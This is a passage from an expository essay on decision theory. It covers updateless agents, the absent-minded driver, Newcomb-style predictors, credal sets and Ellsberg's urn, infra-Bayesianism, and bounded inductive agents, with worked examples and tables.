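The remedy is to draw a complete deterministic policy once and use it wherever the environment refers to the agent. This was hard with *reflective oracles*, which can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. These oracles sometimes answer at random, so identical questions can get different answers. Writing down the whole policy in advance would probably take infinite information. Diffractor considered storing each answer the first time and reusing it, but an environment might make infinitely many queries in one turn and never finish. Diffractor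 also knew no way to keep the policy's later behaviour consistent with the stored answers.

Diffractor also considered a new kind of oracle that would draw complete samples. The usual proof that such an oracle exists works for finitely many players with finitely many moves, but one of its conditions fails in the infinite case. These problems affect particular constructions and don't prove that an updateless AIXI is impossible. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective oracles as an excellent way to place AIXI inside its environment, but they leave updateless decision theory outside the scope of their paper.

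### The absent-minded driver

Sometimes an agent does better by making a new random draw at each decision. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a driver who reaches up to two intersections and can't tell them apart. At the second, he doesn't remember the first. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he drives past both.

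Without a signal, his only deterministic policies are to exit, which earns 0, and to continue, which earns 1. Suppose he makes a fresh draw at each intersection and continues with probability *p*. He exits at the second intersection with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². This is highest at *p* = 2/3.

| Result | Payoff | Fresh draws with *p* = 2/3 | One shared draw with *p* = 2/3 |
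|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first intersection | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Exits at the second | 4 | 2/9 | 0 |
| Drives past both | 1 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| **Average payoff** | | **4/3** | **2/3** |

If he uses one draw for both intersections, he does the same thing at each, so he can never exit at the second. His average payoff is then *p*, which is at most 1. To earn 4/3 with a deterministic policy, he needs to observe something that can differ between the intersections. He could throw a die at each one and continue if it lands on 1 to 4.

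A signal that always differs between the two intersections would be even better. Suppose he knows that one intersection has a petrol station and thinks each is equally likely to have it. If he drives on at the petrol station and exits at the other intersection, he gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, for an average of 2. So when a policy runs more than once, a signal's value depends on how its results at different points are correlated, as well as on how often each result occurs.

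As the LessWrong reference page *Absent-Minded Driver* points out, the absent-minded driver problem contains no predictor. The driver's two decisions are linked only by his bad memory. For a player who remembers everything, randomly choosing a complete policy once can produce the same results as randomizing afresh at each decision. The choice between these methods matters for the driver because his policy runs twice on the same input, as does the policy of an agent whom a predictor simulates.

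Piccione and Rubinstein found the case paradoxical because the driver may want to change his plan when he reaches an intersection. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so he might assign a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. If he keeps that probability fixed and looks for the best new value of *p* for both intersections, he gets 1/3. But a policy with *p* = 1/3 earns an average of only 1, less than his original plan earns.

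Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but don't conflict. At an intersection, the driver controls only what he does there and can treat his behaviour at the other as fixed. If he is at the first and continues, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3, so he expects 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, and exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. An updateless driver doesn't need this calculation, because he judges each rule from the start of the journey and then follows the best one.

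### Predictors that penalise randomising

In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, the being also leaves the second box empty if he predicts that the player will consciously randomise. Nozick's examples are tossing a coin and choosing an action by whether the next object she sees is blue. A player who tosses a fair coin then gets nothing half the time and $1,000 half the time, for an average of $500.

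Without such a rule, a player could profit from a random signal. Suppose the predictor can't foresee a coin toss and fills the second box whenever the player is more likely than not to take only that box. A player who takes only the second box with probability 0.51 then always finds it full. She also takes the extra $1,000 the other 49 percent of the time, so she averages $1,000,490.

The predictor could avoid this without a special penalty. If the player would take the box alone with probability *p*, he could fill it with probability *p*. If his draw is independent of hers, her average payoff is *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is highest when *p* = 1.

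Arbital objects that a penalty makes the reward depend on how the player decides. That objection is fair if the predictor punishes her for tossing a coin that doesn't affect her action, but it is less persuasive if the signal is one of her inputs. "Take only the second box if the next object is blue, and otherwise take both" is a different map from inputs to actions than "take only the second box". UDT1.1 allows the payoff to depend on the map, so an updateless agent picks one that ignores the colour.

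Leslie (1991) imagines a predictor who needs no rule against randomising. The chooser has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding as randomly as he could. In the opaque box he has always found a message from "Professor Laplace" that correctly described his choice. If the million is there only when he takes that box alone, choosing by a fair coin earns $500,500 on average, while taking only that box every time earns $1 million. Against this predictor *q* is 1, so no signal would help in the guessing game either.

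### Keeping the probabilities secret

In a discussion of updateless commitments, a commenter claimed that an agent can always generate a random number, for example from a quantum source, that even an opponent with vastly more computing power can't predict. This is plausible if the quantum event is undetermined and the opponent has to act before seeing the result.

The commenter also claimed that an agent can stop such an opponent from predicting even the probabilities of her actions. She could load random numbers into a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, run it for a certain number of steps and act on the output. She only has to follow one branch of this procedure, while an opponent has to simulate many branches to find the overall probabilities, which takes much more computation.

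This doesn't work against an opponent who knows the procedure and can run it many times. If he runs it 10,000 times with his own random numbers, he will usually know the probability of a given action to within about one percentage point, however complicated each run is. A longer procedure requires more computation from both him and the agent. It might protect her against an opponent with only slightly more computing power, or hide the exact probability of a very rare action, but the commenter claimed more than that.

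Secret information is a better defence. The commenter suggested that the agent could hash obscure details of her own past, which an opponent couldn't reproduce without knowing those details. But he can still average over the probabilities she might be using. Suppose she secretly picks a probability of choosing left, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and uses it in repeated guessing games. In the first game he guesses correctly half the time, as he would against a fair coin. In the second he can guess that she will repeat her first choice, and he will be right two thirds of the time. She would do better to toss a fair coin in each game, even if she told him the odds, because he could learn nothing from earlier tosses.

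The commenter wanted unpredictable odds partly to cheat in counterfactual mugging. With $100 to pay and $1,000 to win, an agent who publicly commits to paying gains $450 on average, and one who could get the same reward without ever paying would gain $500. The agent would therefore spend much less than $50 looking for a way to renege that the proposer would fail to predict, and pay if she couldn't find one. The proposer would try to simulate her search, but the commenter thought the agent would have the advantage unless the proposer knew her entire history.

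An agent who never pays averages only 500*r*, where *r* is the probability that the proposer rewards her when the coin lands in her favour. She does better than an honest payer only if *r* is above 0.9, even ignoring the resources her computations use. A proposer who can't tell whether she would pay may decide not to reward her. The woman in Damascus survives only if Death fails to predict her, but an agent in counterfactual mugging needs Omega to predict that she will pay, so hiding her intentions usually hurts her more than it helps.

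## Choosing when an adversary sets the probabilities

In the guessing game, the value of an agent's signal depended on *q*, the chance that the predictor could compute it. But the agent may have no idea what *q* is, especially if the predictor is a stranger who gains by misleading her. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) uses the economists' word *Knightian* for unpredictability that nobody can reliably describe even with a probability distribution. Radioactive decay isn't Knightian, because physicists know its probabilities.

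She could pick a prior anyway. Alternatively, she could keep every distribution that she can't rule out. A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. Closed means that it includes its own boundary. For a credal set C, the *worst-case rule* gives a policy *f* the value

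V(*f*) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E<sub>P</sub>[U(*f*)],

and tells the agent to choose the policy with the highest value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

### A bet on two signals

Suppose an agent must rely on signal A or signal B, and wins 1 if the one she picks works. An adversary chooses exactly one of them and makes it certain to fail. She has no grounds for any particular probability *t* that the adversary chose A, so her credal set includes every *t* from 0 to 1.

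If she relies on A with probability *p*, she wins with probability *p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*t*. The worst value of *t* is always 0 or 1, so her guaranteed chance of winning is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is largest when *p* = 1/2.

| Policy | Guarantee if the adversary sees only the policy | Guarantee if the adversary also sees the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on A | 0 | 0 |
| Rely on B | 0 | 0 |
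| Toss a fair coin to choose | 1/2 | 0 |

In the last column, the adversary waits for the coin to land and then disables the signal the coin selected. The credal set must then include distributions in which the failing signal always matches her draw, so the coin no longer protects her, even though it is still fair.

Her coin may also be biased. If its chance of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the adversary knows the true figure, she is guaranteed only 0.4. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, allow for this by treating an agent's random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased, insecure or missing.

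### Ellsberg's urn

An agent who follows the worst-case rule can do worse by updating even if nobody predicts her. An urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the agent wins 1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, she learns this and bets on red or black, winning 1 if she is right.

Her credal set contains a distribution for every possible share of black balls, from zero to two thirds. The worst case for either bet is at one of these two extremes.

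| | No black balls | 60 black balls | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw: plan to bet on red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Before the draw: plan to bet on black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After updating on "not yellow": bet on red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After updating on "not yellow": bet on black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, black is the better plan because she wins on all 60 black and yellow balls, however many there are of each. But if she updates every distribution on "not yellow" and applies the rule again, she picks red, because the urn with no black balls is now the worst case for a bet on black. She ignores that the same urn would probably have given her a yellow ball and a win.

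An agent with a single prior can't reverse her preference like this, because what she does after "not yellow" has no effect on her winnings from a yellow ball. If she considers black and yellow equally likely, for example, she is indifferent between red and black both before and after the draw. An agent who minimizes over a credal set can't treat the two cases separately, because which urn is worst depends on her whole policy. So an agent who uses the worst-case rule has a reason to be updateless even when there is no predictor. If she knows she will update, she should pay up to a third of the prize to have somebody place her bet on black in advance.

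Ellsberg's own question was how people choose. Many would rather bet on red than on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first requires it to be below a third and the second above. *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* notes that models with several priors can capture this aversion to imprecision, and argues that they can still satisfy a weaker requirement of consistency over time.

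### Counting what would have happened otherwise

Diffractor and Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and decision in which agents use sets of distributions and keep their original plan after an observation. It is meant for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully, partly because the world contains the agents themselves. Such an agent might still learn that every other bit she sees is a 0. Her hypothesis is then the set of all distributions with that property, and she judges each policy by how it does under the worst of them. Diffractor and Kosoy call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy".

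When the agent observes something, she keeps a record of what her policy would have earned if she had observed something else. In Ellsberg's urn, let *x* be the fraction of balls that are black. On learning that the ball isn't yellow, she keeps the original chances of red and black, 1/3 and *x*, without rescaling them to add to 1. She also keeps a constant, 2/3 − *x*, for what she would have won on yellow. A bet on black is then worth *x* + (2/3 − *x*) = 2/3 whatever *x* is, while a bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *x*), which may be as low as 1/3, so she bets on black, as planned.

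Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale and *b* the constant. It values a payoff function *f* at λE<sub>μ</sub>[*f*] + *b*. If L is 1 where the observation holds and 0 elsewhere, and *g* gives the payoff of the agent's policy, the update is

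(λμ, *b*) → (λμL, *b* + λE<sub>μ</sub>[(1 − L)*g*]).

The agent then rescales the whole set so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. With only one distribution, this gives the same choices as Bayes' law.

To update, she must also know what she would have done after other observations. Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, she gets 1 if she names the side showing and 0 if she doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, she gets 0.5 on tails whatever she says, but on heads she gets 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". She can't assign probabilities to the two environments.

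| Says on heads | Says on tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the coin lands heads and she considers only that case, either answer might earn her nothing, so she has no reason to prefer one. If she also counts what she would have earned on tails, she should give the same answer, "heads" or "tails", that she would have given on tails.

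The update therefore preserves a good policy but doesn't always lead to one. An agent who expects to say "heads" both times can't raise her guarantee by changing either answer alone, though changing both would double it. UDT1 had the same problem with Alice's cards, and the solution is again to choose the whole policy first.

### Making the worst case an accurate prediction

An ordinary environment responds to what an agent does, but Omega also responds to what she would have done. Diffractor and Kosoy represent such predictors with the "Nirvana trick". For each possible policy, they include an environment that behaves as though the predictor had forecast that policy. If the agent ever departs from the forecast, she goes to Nirvana and receives an infinite reward. Murphy wants her to do badly, so he avoids any environment where this could happen. In Newcomb's problem, the trick works like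 this:

| Policy | Environment that forecasts one box | Environment that forecasts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The infra-Bayesian agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this looks like evidential decision theory with zero probability assigned to wrong forecasts. According to the reply, the comparison holds for Newcomb's problem, but the two theories disagree about counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

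Brittany Gelb works through the mugging in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. She treats a wrong forecast as a logical contradiction that contributes no loss, which discourages Murphy much as Nirvana does. She assigns a loss of 0 to winning $10,000, 1 to paying $100, and about 0.99 to getting nothing. The paper is part of her series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend in place of their own introduction.

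If the agent's policy is to pay and Omega forecasts this correctly, her average loss is 0.5. If Omega instead forecasts that she will refuse, she misses the reward on one side of the coin, for an average loss of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the other side leads to a contradiction. Her worst case if she pays is therefore 0.5. Her worst case if she refuses is 0.99, so she pays. The coin has a probability of one half throughout, and she has Knightian uncertainty only about which policy Omega has forecast.

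The trick can fail if a wrong forecast prevents the agent from proving it wrong. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives the example of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, where the first box holds $1 and the second holds $100 or nothing. Suppose the agent would leave the $1 behind if she saw both boxes full, but Murphy picks the environment where the forecast is that she would take both. She finds the second box empty, takes both boxes for $1, and can never contradict the forecast. Her policy then guarantees her no more than always taking both boxes would.

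If the predictor has even a small chance of filling the wrong box, she might see the $100 and prove the forecast wrong, so Murphy has to match her real policy. The post calls problems that always leave a chance to disprove the forecast *pseudocausal*, and counterfactual mugging is one of them. For perfect predictors that leave no such chance, the post adds outcomes that are possible but have an infinitesimal probability.

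Aryal and colleagues built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and tried it on Newcomb's problem with $1 and $10 in the boxes. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent, which is the best policy. But they gave it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested whether it could evaluate whole policies, not how it would respond to an unknown adversary.

### Learning which promises hold

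An agent who faces similar choices again and again could instead learn which signals to trust. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent who chooses from a finite set of options each round, estimates the reward she will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* recommends an option each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if she meets two conditions:

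1. In the long run, her estimates don't exceed her actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than her estimate infinitely often, she tests it infinitely often by following its recommendation. Its rewards in those tests must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy both conditions by holding an auction each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but a small allowance lets it try again indefinitely. The algorithm needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do.

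In one of their examples, the agent chooses each round between a sure amount *x* and the value of a distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The sure amount varies, and the digit's position doubles each round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly *x*. That promise always holds, so her estimate must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If she can't predict the digits, her tests of this hypothesis earn 1/2 on average, so her estimate must also approach at least 1/2. Since she can't keep overestimating, she has to earn the larger of 1/2 and *x* on average, so she must learn to take the digit when *x* is below 1/2 and the sure amount when it is above.

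More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option's payoffs are pseudorandom, the agent learns to earn at least that option's expected payoff on average. Like a logical inductor, she doesn't need to start with the right odds.

The proof doesn't cover a selector who offers only digits that are 0. But the hypothesis that promises nearly 1/2 then fails every test, while the one that promises *x* proves accurate, so the agent learns to take the sure amount. She can learn this without a prior probability that the proposer is a selector, but she has to lose enough bets first.

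If she plays the two-signal bet repeatedly against an adversary who predicts her choice, neither signal ever pays. She can learn to toss a coin if that is one of her options and the adversary can't see the result, because the coin then pays 1/2 on average. If the adversary can see the result, she learns that the coin is worthless too. Oesterheld and colleagues don't require an agent to randomise, partly because she may have no independent source of randomness.

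They also reject *regret*, the shortfall from the best available option, as a general standard. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes the first option with probability *p* has an expected reward of 1/4 + *p*/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)/4 and a regret of *p*²/4. If she never takes that option, her regret is zero but her expected reward is only 1/4, compared with 3/4 if she always takes it.

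When two of these agents play a game against each other, each eventually averages at least her *maximin* payoff, the most she can guarantee with a single fixed action. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two such agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to it. For example, two agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each cares only about the current round.

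This guarantee is weak against an adversary. In the two-signal bet, either fixed choice guarantees no more than 0. If the adversary is the same kind of agent and wins whenever she loses, the theorem allows play in which she wins only one round in ten. A policy of tossing a hidden coin would guarantee her half the rounds.

Learning over many rounds also differs from fixing a policy once in what counts as a single decision. If each request for $100 in a repeated counterfactual mugging is a separate round, the agent gets more in that round by refusing, so she learns to refuse. If she instead chooses between "pay whenever asked" and "never pay" before each toss, paying earns more on average, so she learns to pay. Gelb's infra-Bayesian agent also learns over repeated games, but that agent's loss covers the whole game, including the coin outcome where Omega gives the reward.

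Finally, the guarantees for an inductive agent apply only in the long run. They don't determine how she should bet on the first digit, and they offer little protection if one of her tests does irreversible harm. An agent who fixes a policy from a prior or a credal set can use it to choose a single bet, but she depends on the prior or set being sensible.

### What caution costs

The worst-case rule seems too cautious if there may be no adversary. Suppose signal A works 90 percent of the time when nobody interferes, and B works only when A doesn't. An adversary, if there is one, reads the agent's policy and disables the signal she is more likely to use. Her chances of winning are:

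| Policy | No adversary | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Always rely on A | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rely on A with probability 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If she can't rule out an adversary, under the worst-case rule she should toss the coin, however unlikely the adversary seems. A Bayesian would estimate the probability *a* that an adversary exists. Always relying on A then wins with probability 0.9(1 − *a*), which beats tossing the coin if *a* is below about 0.44. The compromise in the middle row minimises the largest regret. Whether or not an adversary exists, it falls about 0.22 short of the best policy for that case. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) studies how to use regret with sets of probabilities when an agent wants a short list of options instead of a single choice.

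Caution can matter even more in counterfactual mugging. Under the worst-case rule, an agent whose credal set includes certainty that the proposer is a selector refuses to pay, however large the promised reward. At Nesov's stakes, a Bayesian pays unless she is about 98 percent sure that he is a selector. But an agent doesn't have to include every suspicion in her credal set. If she can cap the probability of a selector at one half, paying is worth at least 0.5 × 4,950 − 0.5 × 100 = $2,425, so she pays under the worst-case rule.

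Diffractor and Kosoy point out that an agent with no real adversary will do better than her guarantee, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a less cautious policy might do better still. Appel and Kosoy (2025) give a stronger reply in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each of which gives a set of possible distributions for every action. Nature can choose from the set adversarially and adapt to what the agent has done. For each hypothesis, they measure the agent's regret against the best guarantee she could have had if she had known it was true. If her regret is low for every hypothesis, her average reward is close to or above the best guarantee offered by any true hypothesis.

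So if one of her hypotheses is that signal A works at least 90 percent of the time, and this is true, she learns to win about 90 percent of the time. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for some kinds of problem, total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and an agent who makes only one choice has no earlier rounds to learn from.

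Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious in a game with two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. Regret here means the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world.

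| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median total regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

With the right prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in mostly risky worlds and far better in mostly safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 in the mostly safe worlds amounts to 99 pulls of the worse lever. The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent was badly wrong about the risk.

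The Bayesian could also have avoided the trap without a nearly accurate prior. The reported regrets imply that each pull of a trapped lever loses an expected 9.6, while the better lever gains only 0.4 per pull in a safe world. An agent who has worked out which lever is better should therefore avoid that lever if she thinks there is more than a 4 percent chance that the world is risky. A moderately suspicious prior would have given the Bayesian much of the same protection, though it would also have made her overcautious in safe worlds.

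In another of their experiments, one lever's chance of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and both can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first lever has paid more for many rounds, because an adversary might be baiting it. Some Bayesian agents did worse, but Aryal and colleagues had given them priors that put all their probability on one extreme case. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever.

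On episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Daniel Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over her credal set. Kosoy first said that it's unclear how to take such an average when the space of possibilities has infinitely many dimensions. The original two-signal bet, where A and B start out equal, avoids this problem because it has only one unknown number, but averaging still removes the agent's reason to toss a coin. If she gives every value of *t* equal weight, relying on A, relying on B and tossing a coin all seem to win half the time.

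A Bayesian can avoid this mistake by considering how the adversary responds to her policy. If there is any chance that he reads it and disables the signal she prefers, she does better by tossing a coin. But she has to think of such an adversary in advance, just as an agent with a credal set does. If both agents assume that nobody can see their coins, both will toss one, and an adversary who can see the coins will beat them every time.
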